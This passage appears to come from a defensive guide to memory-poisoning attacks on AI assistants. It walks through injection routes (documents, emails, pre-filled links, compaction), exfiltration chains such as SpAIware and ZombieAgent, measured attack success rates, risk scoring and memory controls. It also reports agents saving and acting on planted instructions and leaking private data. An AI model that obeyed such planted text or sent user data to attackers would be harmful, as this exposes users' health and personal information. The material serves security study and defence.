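4. A doctor later asks about patient A. The search recalls the attacker's records, which now look like ordinary requests, and the agent returns B's data.

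Dong and colleagues tested the attack on agents for online shopping, health records and general questions. On average, they got malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended false reasoning in 76.8%.

These rates may not hold in a system that people already use. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health-records agent. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama 3.1 8B. When they added six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

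The two models resisted for different reasons. With GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records crowded out most of the attacker's, and the injection rate fell from 100% to 26.67%. With Llama, the injection rate stayed at almost 100%, but the model followed the correct examples. Using four attack queries instead of two made little difference. The experiment shows that a test on an empty memory can greatly overstate the risk, but it used one pair of patients and two small models, so it does not show that MINJA fails in general.

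The protection came from correct records on the same subject. The example user may have no earlier record of an airline's rebooking desk, in which case nothing in her store would compete with M3.

This route matters for the office version of the assistant. With a personal account, the attacker would first have to log in as the user, which the example threat model rules out. Dong and colleagues argue that hijacking an account is still far more feasible than gaining developer access to the system.

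### Calling the memory tool from a document

An attacker who can't log in or reach the memory store has to get the assistant to write to it. The simplest way is through a document that contains an instruction to save something.

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a Google Doc could trigger the tool ChatGPT used to save memories. He published the results in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*. ChatGPT saved every bullet point in his document as a memory and used those memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. Hidden instructions could also delete all existing memories, so a threat model should list lost memories as well as false ones.

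Web pages were harder to use. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page but at first did not call the memory tool. He got around this by having the page request an image and then a memory, which worked two or three times. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because the false memories affected every later conversation.

These were demonstrations on an early version of the feature, with no reported success rate. ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved something, so an attentive user could have noticed. Other assistants may give no such sign. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests whether content in a mailbox can enter a personal agent's memory without the user seeing it and then change what the agent does in a later session. The attack succeeded on every model and agent framework tested, at what the paper calls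 non-trivial rates.

### Waiting for the user's next message

A developer might stop the assistant from saving anything right after it reads outside content. An attacker can get around this by hiding text that instructs the assistant to wait and save something once the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" or "thanks". The assistant then calls the memory tool after a message from the user, so the user appears to have requested the write.

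Rehberger got this to work on ChatGPT only intermittently. In February 2025 he used the technique to write to Gemini's long-term memory.

A dormant instruction is already in memory, whereas the text that causes a delayed write is still only in the conversation. One attack can use both. A test that checks memory as soon as the assistant has read a document may miss a delayed write.

### Links that write the user's message

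Many assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a message already filled in. A website can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Besides requesting the summary, the message may include an instruction to remember the company that runs the site as a trusted source.

Links that carry prompts to AI assistants are the entry route with the best evidence from actual use. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had examined such links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Some tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Ready-made tools for adding such links to websites as buttons were freely available, and their makers advertised them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

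The figures cover only attempts, not how many users clicked or how many memories changed. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. All the companies were real businesses, so the evidence concerns aggressive marketing more than crime. But the method would work equally well for a criminal, and promotional memories can also do harm. If an assistant has learned to trust a health website, it may also trust comments that strangers post there.

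Pre-filled links also obscure provenance, because their text arrives in the user's message box and simple software would record it as something she said. If the stranger's airline notice contained such a link, M3 could enter the store with the same recorded source as M1. The developer needs to treat a pre-filled message as outside content until the user has read and approved it.

### Automatic notes, summaries and procedures

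Some memory software saves content without a command. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides memory writes into four channels by what starts the write and what decides its content.

- **Explicit instruction.** Text tells the assistant to save something, and the assistant saves what the text specifies. Rehberger's document used this channel.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the model to save relevant or important information, and the model judges what qualifies. The false airline notice needs no command here, because a contact address looks worth keeping.
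- **Compaction.** The software summarises the conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends. The summarising prompt and the model together decide what survives.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent finishes a task, judges that the method is worth reusing and saves it as a set of steps.

An attacker can exploit compaction by repeating a claim in several places, because the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. He can also make his text long enough to fill the context window, so that the software summarises the conversation while the text is still in it. In 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, content from a malicious web page could enter the automatic summary of one session and influence later ones.

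A poisoned procedure may become more entrenched with use. Agents that refine their own procedures treat a run without errors as evidence that every step is sound. Suppose the example assistant's saved procedure for rebooking cancelled flights included emailing the address in M3. The email would go out without an error each time, so later revisions would build on that step.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to compare these channels. It contains 3,240 test cases, each with hostile text in material that the agent handles during an ordinary task. After the session, a language model checks whether the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in memory. A new session then tests whether the memory affects the agent's response to a related request. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same language model for both.

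| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used later, if written | Hermes: written | Hermes: used later, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
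| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Hostile step in a learned procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The paper calls the first measure its attack success rate, although it counts only successful writes. The second measure excludes cases where the write failed.

The delayed command entered memory far more often than the direct one, especially in OpenClaw. A safeguard that checks only for immediate commands would therefore miss the more successful type. False facts, the type closest to M3, rarely entered OpenClaw's memory but entered Hermes's in nearly two thirds of cases.

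Both agents used the same model, so the difference between them comes from the surrounding software. Hermes is easier to poison because of features that also help it with long tasks. It saves to memory more readily and starts compaction at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw looks in memory only when it calls a search tool.

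For emails, web pages and Slack messages, the researchers put the hostile text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A product that fetches its own material might label it less clearly, so these rates may not apply to it.

### From a successful write to a harmful action

An entry does harm only if the assistant later recalls and uses it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the writing, recall and use of false memories separately.

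The study paired 700 hostile goals with documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change the assistant's conversation, for example by planting a false preference. In the other 200, it was to change what the assistant does with its tools. One language model proposed wording for the attack, and another reviewed the failures and suggested improvements. The finished wording could be used with any goal in any document. The attacker could not see the user's memories or take part in later conversations.

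For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the goals and opened new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory and half were not. The table covers related requests for goals that involve tools.

| Model | Written with the model's own memory tool | Recalled, if written | Used, if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
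| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's headline range of 60–89%, in the last column, applies only once the model has recalled the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom wrote such memories but acted on 60% of those it recalled. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages, attacks on tool use succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases with related requests, depending on the model, and in 0% to 5% with unrelated requests.

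Claude stored 64.2% of the false memories meant to change conversation, about ten times the share it stored of those involving tools. A developer who tested only for hostile actions would therefore think Claude much safer than it is.

The design of the memory software also affected write rates, which were lower for all six models when a separate memory manager decided what to save. GPT-5.5 wrote nearly every false preference in a set-up like ChatGPT's but fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The quality of the attack mattered too. A simpler attack, which hid the goal in an invented user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a developer who sees a few handwritten attacks fail has learned little about how the system would hold up against a persistent attacker.

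The researchers also took some attacks that had already worked in the simulation and tried them on the public websites. The target memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results confirm that the method carries over to real products, but because the attacks were preselected, they don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a case almost identical to M3. In one example of their GhostWriter attack, an email states that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends the user's mail there. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, and ran them on five memory systems with four models. Each agent already held memories from a simulated working week.

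On average, about 98% of the attacks entered memory. About 60% of recalled memories changed the agent's behaviour. This activation rate is a share of recalled memories, not of all attacks. The 98% mainly reflects how much these agents save, since most kept some version of every email and had no active defence. The two systems that sometimes failed to retain the attack, Mem0 and ExpeL, rewrite content before storing it.

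An attacker can also word an entry so that the search will find it. Both teams describe rewording a false memory until its meaning is closer to requests the user is likely to make. Even a stranger who knows nothing about the user's trips could guess that she will one day ask about a cancelled flight. Torres and colleagues add that coworkers, contractors and suppliers can write more convincing messages, because they know names and current projects. The example threat model should therefore list both strangers and the user's correspondents as possible attackers.

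### What memory adds to a false claim

M3 lacks the sender, date and subject line of the stranger's email. Dash and colleagues attribute this loss partly to compaction instructions, which typically do not require the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. The model also cannot reliably tell where each statement in a long context came from. Summarising can also make a claim sound more certain, as happened to some users' own statements in the PASB test.

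Recall may then move the claim into the more trusted system prompt, as Rehberger found in ChatGPT and as Hermes does. The way memories are presented to the model also matters. ExpeL presents them as examples of earlier attempts, and it had the lowest activation rates in the GhostWriter tests, from 28% to 63%. But it followed a standard prompt injection 92% of the time, while most of the other agents almost always resisted it, so presenting memories as examples is not a general defence.

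The agent's own work can strengthen a hostile entry further. Gadgil and colleagues repeated some attacks after an unrelated session. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the code that exposes the login key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. The researchers attribute the rise to the file the model had written in the first session, which made the code look like normal practice in the project. In one case, GPT-5.2 moved the instruction to install the flawed package into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

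An assistant can refuse a malicious instruction and still leave it in memory. Claude Opus 4.7 never recommended the credit card that a planted rule promoted, but the rule was still in memory after nine of ten sequences. The model told the user about the suspicious rule and asked whether to delete it. Asking before editing the user's files is reasonable, but until the user answers, a weaker model that opens the same workspace may obey the rule. Developers should record separately whether the assistant obeyed the entry and whether the entry is still in memory.

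### False facts contain no command to detect

M3 gives no orders. It is a false fact, and the assistant sends mail to the wrong address because it is trying to help.

Filters for prompt injection can work much better on commands than on false statements or polite requests. Torres and colleagues wrote each GhostWriter attack in two versions, one that gave orders and one that made false statements or polite requests. PromptArmor, a detector that asks a language model to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of the first group and 6% of the second. Because the second group includes polite requests, the 6% is not a detection rate for false statements alone. Another detector, DataFilter, caught no attacks in either group.

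Dash and colleagues grouped attacks differently and found the same pattern. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repeated claims, and 42.5% of those that read like legitimate content. Further training on memory attacks almost closed the gap between the groups for another detector, PIGuard, but it still missed more than half of each.

Better training may help with style, but a false address can look exactly like a true one. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes deleted the planted credit-card rule, and once explained that the rule contradicted a written policy of not favouring brands. M3 contradicts nothing in the example assistant's memory, so to catch it the software would need to check it against something else, such as the airline's website or an earlier message that the user trusts.

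Some attacks are weaker when they don't use a command. In the GhostWriter tests, facts and polite requests were much less effective at making agents exceed limits the user had set, such as never sending email without her review. The agents tended to treat these facts and requests as optional. But the same kinds of text led agents to leak private information about as often as they achieved the attacker's other main goals. The entry list needs separate rows for stored instructions and false facts, because a control that stops one may not stop the other.

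### Reasons to doubt the highest rates

Some agents protect their memory better than these experiments suggest. Gadgil and colleagues tried to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files by showing them hostile outside content. This rarely worked, and they suggest that the agents treat those files as more privileged than other text. They tried this only in an early exploration and don't report a success rate.

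The finding is compatible with the high write rates in *Hidden in Memory*. Claude Code and Codex would have had to edit files that hold the user's standing instructions. ChatGPT and similar assistants have a tool for saving new facts during conversation, so writing to memory is a much smaller step for them. Pulipaka and colleagues also refined their wording through repeated trials. The example assistant is more like ChatGPT and similar assistants, because it routinely saves details from the mail it reads.

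Most of the evidence comes from simulations. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark for poisoning through agent memory, also uses sandboxed tasks and synthetic records. Such tests can show that an attack is possible and how designs compare, but not how often anyone attempts it.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. This is one practitioner's judgement, and a low number of known cases could partly reflect poor detection. Kasabji points out that an attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account, which are the signs ordinary security tools look for.

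Some cases already come close to criminal use, though they require more access than an email provides. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that spread malicious add-ons through ClawHub, a site for sharing agent skills. The add-ons altered agents' memory files so that the attack would persist. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects. Anthropic has since fixed that weakness.

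A list of entry routes should record the kind of evidence behind each one. For the example assistant, companies already use pre-filled links to plant promotional memories, while the evidence for the false airline notice comes from laboratory tests with similar emails. Malicious add-ons belong on the list only if the user can install them.

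## Tracing and ranking attacks that use both directions

The lists of entries and exits include the false airline notice and sent email, but they do not show that the notice can cause the assistant to send the email. A developer can find such combinations with a table that has a row for each entry route and a column for each exit channel. Each cell records what an item stored through that route could cause the assistant to send through that channel.

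To fill in a cell, the developer follows the stored item forward:

1. What would the assistant save from this source, a fact or an instruction?
2. Which later request would recall it?
3. What private data would be in the context window by then?
4. Would the assistant use this channel for the request anyway, or only because of the stored item?
5. Who would receive the data?

In the cell that pairs a stranger's email as the way in with sent email as the way out, the stored item is a fact, M3. A rebooking request makes the assistant recall M3 together with M2. The assistant would email the airline for such a request anyway, but here the stranger receives the message.

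| Entry route | Sent email | Web address or image | Reply on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | The assistant saves M3 and later sends M2 to the false desk | A stored instruction makes the assistant put M2 into an image address | The assistant gives her M3, and she contacts the false desk herself |
| Web page | The page lists the false desk, with the same result | The same, if the assistant saves an instruction from the page | The assistant repeats a false claim without its source |
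| Pre-filled link | The software records the false address as her own statement | The same, with the instruction recorded as hers | The assistant recommends a company's booking site, where she types in M2 |

The attack in the email column needs only a false fact, because rebooking a flight already involves writing to someone. No ordinary request calls for putting M2 into an image address, so the attack in that column needs a stored instruction, which a filter is more likely to catch. In the last column, the assistant sends nothing to the attacker, so a control on outgoing data would miss the attack. The table omits search queries because they go to a search company, not to the attacker.

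### SpAIware: a stored instruction that copied later chats

Johann Rehberger had already shown that a document could write to ChatGPT's memory. He then combined this with a data leak he had reported to OpenAI in April 2023, which worked by loading images from outside servers. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Embrace The Red in September 2024, describes the combined attack, the first well-documented case of a poisoned memory leading to continuing data theft. Manuel Herrador and Rehberger followed it with a journal article in *Future Generation Computer Systems* (2026).

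The attack on ChatGPT's macOS app went as follows:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contained hidden instructions.
2. ChatGPT saved an instruction to memory. It required ChatGPT to add the user's messages and its own replies to the address of an image on the attacker's server.
3. Every new conversation included the saved memories, so the instruction came back each time.
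4. The app loaded the image, which could be invisible, and the text reached the server.

The attacker didn't need to know what the user's memories contained. If the example user had been the victim, M2 would have leaked as soon as she or ChatGPT mentioned her medication.

OpenAI handled the two halves of the attack chain separately. In May 2024, it closed the report about planted memories as a model safety issue. Rehberger sent a demonstration of the whole chain in June, and in September OpenAI released a version of the app that blocked the chain's route for sending data out. Rehberger said that websites and documents could still make ChatGPT store whatever memories an attacker chose.

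Data could still leak through this exit because OpenAI's December 2023 fix covered only the web version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps shipped with the same weakness. An entry-by-exit table therefore has to list each app separately, even when the apps share an account and memories.

In 2025 Rehberger also reproduced the chain in another company's coding tool, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*. That tool saved memories without asking the user to approve them.

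### ZombieAgent: stored rules that fetch further instructions

By late 2025 OpenAI had added several barriers. ChatGPT would open web addresses only as given, without changes, so an attacker could no longer make it add private text to the end of an address. It would not open an attacker's address stored in its memory. Once a chat had used a connector, such as the link to Gmail, ChatGPT could not use memory in that chat.

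*ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes an attack that begins when the user shares a file with ChatGPT. The file plants two rules in ChatGPT's memory. The first makes ChatGPT look for an email from the attacker every time the user sends a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second makes it save any sensitive information the user shares.

OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after a connector but not before one, so ChatGPT could read the rule in memory and then open Gmail. The web addresses were in the email, one for each letter and digit, so the rule contained none that OpenAI could block. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the addresses in sequence, without having to alter any of them.

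Malicious instructions enter this chain at two points, the file and the email. Someone inspecting the memory store would have found a rule about reading mail, but no stolen data and no destination for it. An attacker with this kind of access could presumably change the instructions later by sending a new email. For each cell in the table, a developer should therefore also ask what else a stored item could make the assistant read.

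The second rule gives an attacker more data to steal. Such a rule could cause the example assistant to save M2 if it had never done so. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. M2 therefore needs protection from tampering as well as disclosure.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*. In its timeline, Radware lists a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but doesn't give the number of attempts.

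The underlying technique is now harder to use. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent web index has already recorded that exact address as public. Otherwise, it looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI claims only that this prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, not that the page is trustworthy.

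Even that claim has limits. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to use one for each letter and digit. He had not retested ChatGPT when he wrote this. He also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of what they build, much as happened with the macOS app.

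### Chains that need no poisoned memory

In July 2026 a similar spelling trick worked on Claude. Willison (2026) explains that Claude could open only addresses that the user had entered or its own search tool had returned. Ayush Paul, who found the hole, built a website for a fictional coffee shop. The blogger dyb writes in *The Read-Only Lie* that Claude followed links on the site that spelled out the user's name, employer and home town. In response, Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on outside pages.

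In this case, the private data came from Claude's memories, and the hostile text took effect in the same conversation, without the attacker planting anything in memory. The table needs to cover such attacks too, because even a perfect defence against memory poisoning would not stop them.

An attack may even send data out through the assistant provider's own services. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack that had Claude copy the user's last conversation into a file, then sent the file out through Anthropic's file-upload service. A rule that allowed traffic only to trusted companies could well have let the upload through. The security company Tenable has reported several more flaws in ChatGPT that could expose memories and chat history, in some cases when the user only asked a question.

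### Trojan Hippo: how often a dormant instruction works

Demonstrations on live products show that a chain is possible, but they rarely show how often it works. Piet and colleagues measured the success rate of their Trojan Hippo attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, which plants a dormant instruction in the assistant's memory when the user has it read or search her inbox. After up to 100 harmless sessions, the user raises one of five trigger subjects, such as health, and gives personal details like her medicines and her doctor's name. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails those details to the attacker.

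Because the attacker knows the system prompt and memory design, he can test the attack on a copy of the assistant. The researchers automated this by having a language model write variations of the email and trying each one in a fresh environment. A second model scored each email from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The search kept a varied set of promising emails, which stopped it from settling on one approach too early.

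The researchers ran a separate search for each combination of subject and memory design. They tested the best email from each search on four new cases with different names and wording. With five subjects, each memory design had 20 test cases, so each case counts for five percentage points. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the theft succeeded after 100 harmless sessions with no memory defence.

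| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list of saved facts | 85% | 15% |
| Facts extracted by a second model | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable archive | 85% | 80% |
| Rolling history | 100% | 60% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that the attack depends on memory. Among the memory designs, extracted facts had the lowest rate with Gemini and the highest with GPT-5-mini, so a developer can't rely on the choice of design as a defence.

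The attack did not weaken with time either. With Gemini, its success rate stayed high from immediately after the email through 100 sessions. But success depended heavily on the order of the conversations in between. When Piet and colleagues put the same 100 conversations into 20 random orders, the standard deviation of the success rate was 43% for the archive and 33% for the rolling history. With the rolling history, 14 of the orders gave a success rate of 100%, and the other six gave much lower rates. A single percentage in the table can therefore combine some histories where the attack always works with others where it often fails.

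The user might not notice anything wrong, because Gemini still completed the user's own request in 77.5% to 90% of attacked runs with memory, depending on the memory design.

Piet and colleagues also tested the emails tuned for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, on the larger GPT-5. The emails worked in 70% of cases with the archive, 35% with the rolling history, 5% with the explicit list and none with extracted facts. These rates probably understate the risk, because the search did not adapt the emails to GPT-5.

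The study dates from May 2026, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which could have higher or lower attack success rates. The highest rates are also for an attacker who knows how the assistant works and has prepared for it. Simple controls on memory cut the success rate to 5% or less in most set-ups, but they also make the assistant less useful.

For the example assistant, the closest equivalent is a stored instruction to forward anything the user says about her health. The experiment measured theft of what users typed in the final session. If the assistant had recalled M2 into the same context window, it could presumably have sent M2 too.

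An attack chain can also continue after the assistant first refuses to act on it. In tests by the security company IronCore Labs, the agent OpenClaw recognized many attack emails and took no action, but it still copied parts of them into its daily memory files, sometimes word for word.

### Ranking chains by likelihood and harm

Even a small table can contain more attack chains than a developer can address at once. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) offers a way to rank them. It adapts a risk assessment from a cybersecurity standard for cars and applies it to attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents.

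They rate harm on five levels, from negligible to critical, in four areas: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The overall rating is the highest of the four. For privacy, revealing which town the user is in is moderate, revealing her calendar is severe, and revealing sensitive data such as emails or passwords is critical. M2 is health information, so revealing it is probably critical too.

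For likelihood, they score six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, and take the average:

*L* = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

An average of 2.4 or more counts as very likely, and an average from 1.8 up to 2.4 counts as likely. Most of the attacks score 2.5 because the attacker needs only a laptop, ordinary computing skills, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare, and the victim only has to do something routine, such as asking about her email. A matrix then combines likelihood and harm into a risk level.

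Here is how three chains for the example assistant might score, with the six factors in the order of the formula.

| Chain | Factor scores | Likelihood | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false airline notice leads the assistant to email M2 to the stranger | 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 1 | 2.5, very likely | Critical | Critical |
| A dormant instruction forwards her health questions | 3, 2, 3, 0, 2, 2 | 2.0, likely | Critical | Very high |
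| A pre-filled link makes the assistant promote a booking site | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.7, very likely | Minor | Medium |

The dormant instruction gets 0 for knowledge because the Trojan Hippo attacker knows how the assistant is built. The false notice requires neither that knowledge nor technical skill. The promotional link is the easiest of the three, but the user may lose only a few dollars by booking on a worse site.

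Nassi and colleagues gave disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory the lowest risk of any threat they assessed, considering only its effect on the user's state of mind. Their ratings are also slightly inconsistent, since they call this harm minor in the text, which would make the risk medium under their own matrix. M3 begins with this kind of disinformation and ends with a stranger reading about the user's medication. A developer should therefore rate the harm at the end of the chain, because rating each entry route separately would put M3 near the bottom of the list.

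The likelihood score has a weakness when an attack has several steps. Because it is an average, five factors at 3 and one at 0 still give 2.5, or "very likely". A chain, however, fails if any one of its steps fails. Its chance of success is a product:

*P* = *P*(request comes) × *P*(saved) × *P*(recalled, if saved) × *P*(sent, if recalled)

To take invented numbers, suppose the user has a 10% chance of needing to rebook a flight this year, and the assistant saves the false address 60% of the time, recalls it 90% of the time and then sends M2 50% of the time. The chain succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.7%. A chain rated "very likely" can therefore still be improbable for one person.

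A low success rate matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which user he reaches, because sending the same attack to more people takes almost no extra effort, as Nassi and colleagues note. If the same notice reached 100,000 people using assistants like this one, it would succeed about 2,700 times. A developer therefore needs both the average score, which is a reasonable guide to whether anyone will try a chain, and measured rates for each step, which show how often an attempt would work.

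The scores also need updating as defences change. The original ratings apply to Gemini before Google deployed new protections in 2025. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a suitable combination of defences would lower the average score to about 1.2 and the risk of email theft from critical to medium. They assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, AI expertise and months of work to get past the defences. But ZombieAgent used a prepared list of links to get past OpenAI's ban on altering web addresses, so a developer shouldn't lower a score based on an estimate alone.

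### Using leaked memories to write a better injection

In the chains so far, an injection leads to a leak, but a leak could also make the next injection more effective. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how an attacker could instruct Claude to summarise a user's past conversations and build a profile of her. If such a profile showed which airline the example user flies with, and when, an attacker could send a notice that names both. The assistant might be more likely to save that notice, and would be more likely to recall it when the user asks about the trip.

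This effect is inferred from how the attacks work, not measured. It is plausible because Torres and colleagues observed that insiders' knowledge makes their messages more convincing, and a leaked profile would give a stranger some of that knowledge. The profile would also help the stranger word a false memory to match the user's likely requests.

Radware demonstrated a simpler version of the loop, in which the attacker uses leaked data only to find new recipients. ChatGPT sends email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker, whose server automatically sends the same malicious email to each address.

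When stolen data arrives, the Trojan Hippo attacker also learns that his wording worked and can reuse it on other people with the same assistant.

If the inference is right, seemingly harmless memories need more protection than their content suggests. Few people would mind a stranger knowing M1, that the user prefers aisle seats. But an attacker who knew it could make a fake notice look more genuine to her and to the assistant by offering her an aisle seat on the next flight.

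## Choosing controls for each direction

After ranking the attack chains, the developer chooses controls that break them. A control can act when the assistant writes a memory, while the memory is in storage, when the assistant recalls it, or when data leaves. The developer needs to know what each control stops, what gets past it, and what drawbacks it has for the user.

### Screening content before it enters memory

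A screening classifier checks content before it enters memory and blocks or removes whatever looks like an attack. Microsoft uses such classifiers in Microsoft 365 Copilot to remove injected instructions before the software writes anything. Screening requires no action from the user and can stop the cruder stored commands. But it can reject harmless entries, and it tends to miss attacks that contain no command.

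*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured both problems in Aegis, an open-source memory system from the author's company. Aegis checks the format of each entry, looks for passwords and personal data, and applies fixed rules for typical injection phrases. It also uses a language model to check riskier entries. The table compares Aegis with other screens on 250 indirect injections and 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks.

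| Screen | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis without a language model | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 3.5% |

With the first screen, a user who often writes about computer security could lose two in five of those notes. Aegis raises far fewer false alarms, but its injection rules caught none of the indirect attacks. Without the language model, it caught attacks only through its search for passwords and personal data, which flagged text in them that looked like login details.

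Karunanidhi then tried attacks that contained no command. For each of 120 questions about long chat histories, a language model wrote three short exchanges asserting the same wrong answer, such as that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. Screening blocked none of these 360 false memories. They made up only 1.2% of the store, but the assistant's accuracy on the questions fell from 85% to 30%.

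Karunanidhi argues that a better text classifier would not solve this, because an M3 statement has nothing wrong with it except that it is false, and a screen that already had the right answer would not need the memory. The measurement covers one system and an attacker who did not try to improve the wording. But the argument applies to any screen that checks only the text, so a developer can't rely on such a screen to catch M3.

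### Ranking memories by their source

If the wording of M3 gives nothing away, its source might. Aegis records the channel each memory came through and uses it at recall to decide which memories the model sees. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

Similarity measures how close the memory is in meaning to the user's request. The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and outside content has a value of 0. Aegis originally used a similarity weight *w*ₛ of 0.60 and a trust weight *w*ₜ of 0.15. Karunanidhi also tested 0.45 and 0.35, which give more weight to the source.

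In the experiment, the false memories had a similarity to the question 0.32 higher than the true ones did, because the attacker had reused the question's wording. The table applies both settings to invented similarities with the same gap.

| Memory | Original weights | Raised weights |
|---|---|---|
| True, from the user, similarity 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False, from outside, similarity 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
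| True, from outside, similarity 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

The false memory ranks above the user's memory with the original weights. Raising the weights fixes this, but it also makes a true memory from outside rank below the user's, even when it matches the request perfectly. The penalty for coming from outside is now so large that no outside memory can rank above a moderately relevant one from the user.

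The measurements follow the same pattern. The original weights raised accuracy under attack from 30.0% with no defence to 31.7%, which is not a statistically significant improvement. The raised weights brought it to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the false memories and marked the genuine answers as coming from outside. With the raised weights, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and recall found none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions.

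That last test is an extreme case, but the example user depends on outside content too. Her real flight confirmation arrives by email, as M3 did. A penalty strong enough to keep M3 out could also stop the assistant from recalling when her flight leaves. In the experiment, the assistant usually said it didn't know, which is safer than a wrong answer but still leaves the user without the information.

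Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the recalled text may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering the untrusted text's score, but has not built or tested this. Information-flow control lets the assistant recall an untrusted memory but restricts how the assistant can use it.

### Checking whether the user asked for the write

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a second check, called Task Adherence, at the write step. It looks for mismatches between what the user wants and what the assistant is doing with its tools. Microsoft says Copilot is designed to run it on every explicit memory write.

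Suppose the user asks for a summary of a document, and hidden text in the document tells the assistant to save a new contact. A classifier might miss the instruction if the wording is unusual. A check that compares the user's request with the assistant's tool calls should still catch it, because the user asked for a summary and the assistant is calling its memory tool. The check should also catch a write delayed until the user says "thanks", which isn't a request to save anything.

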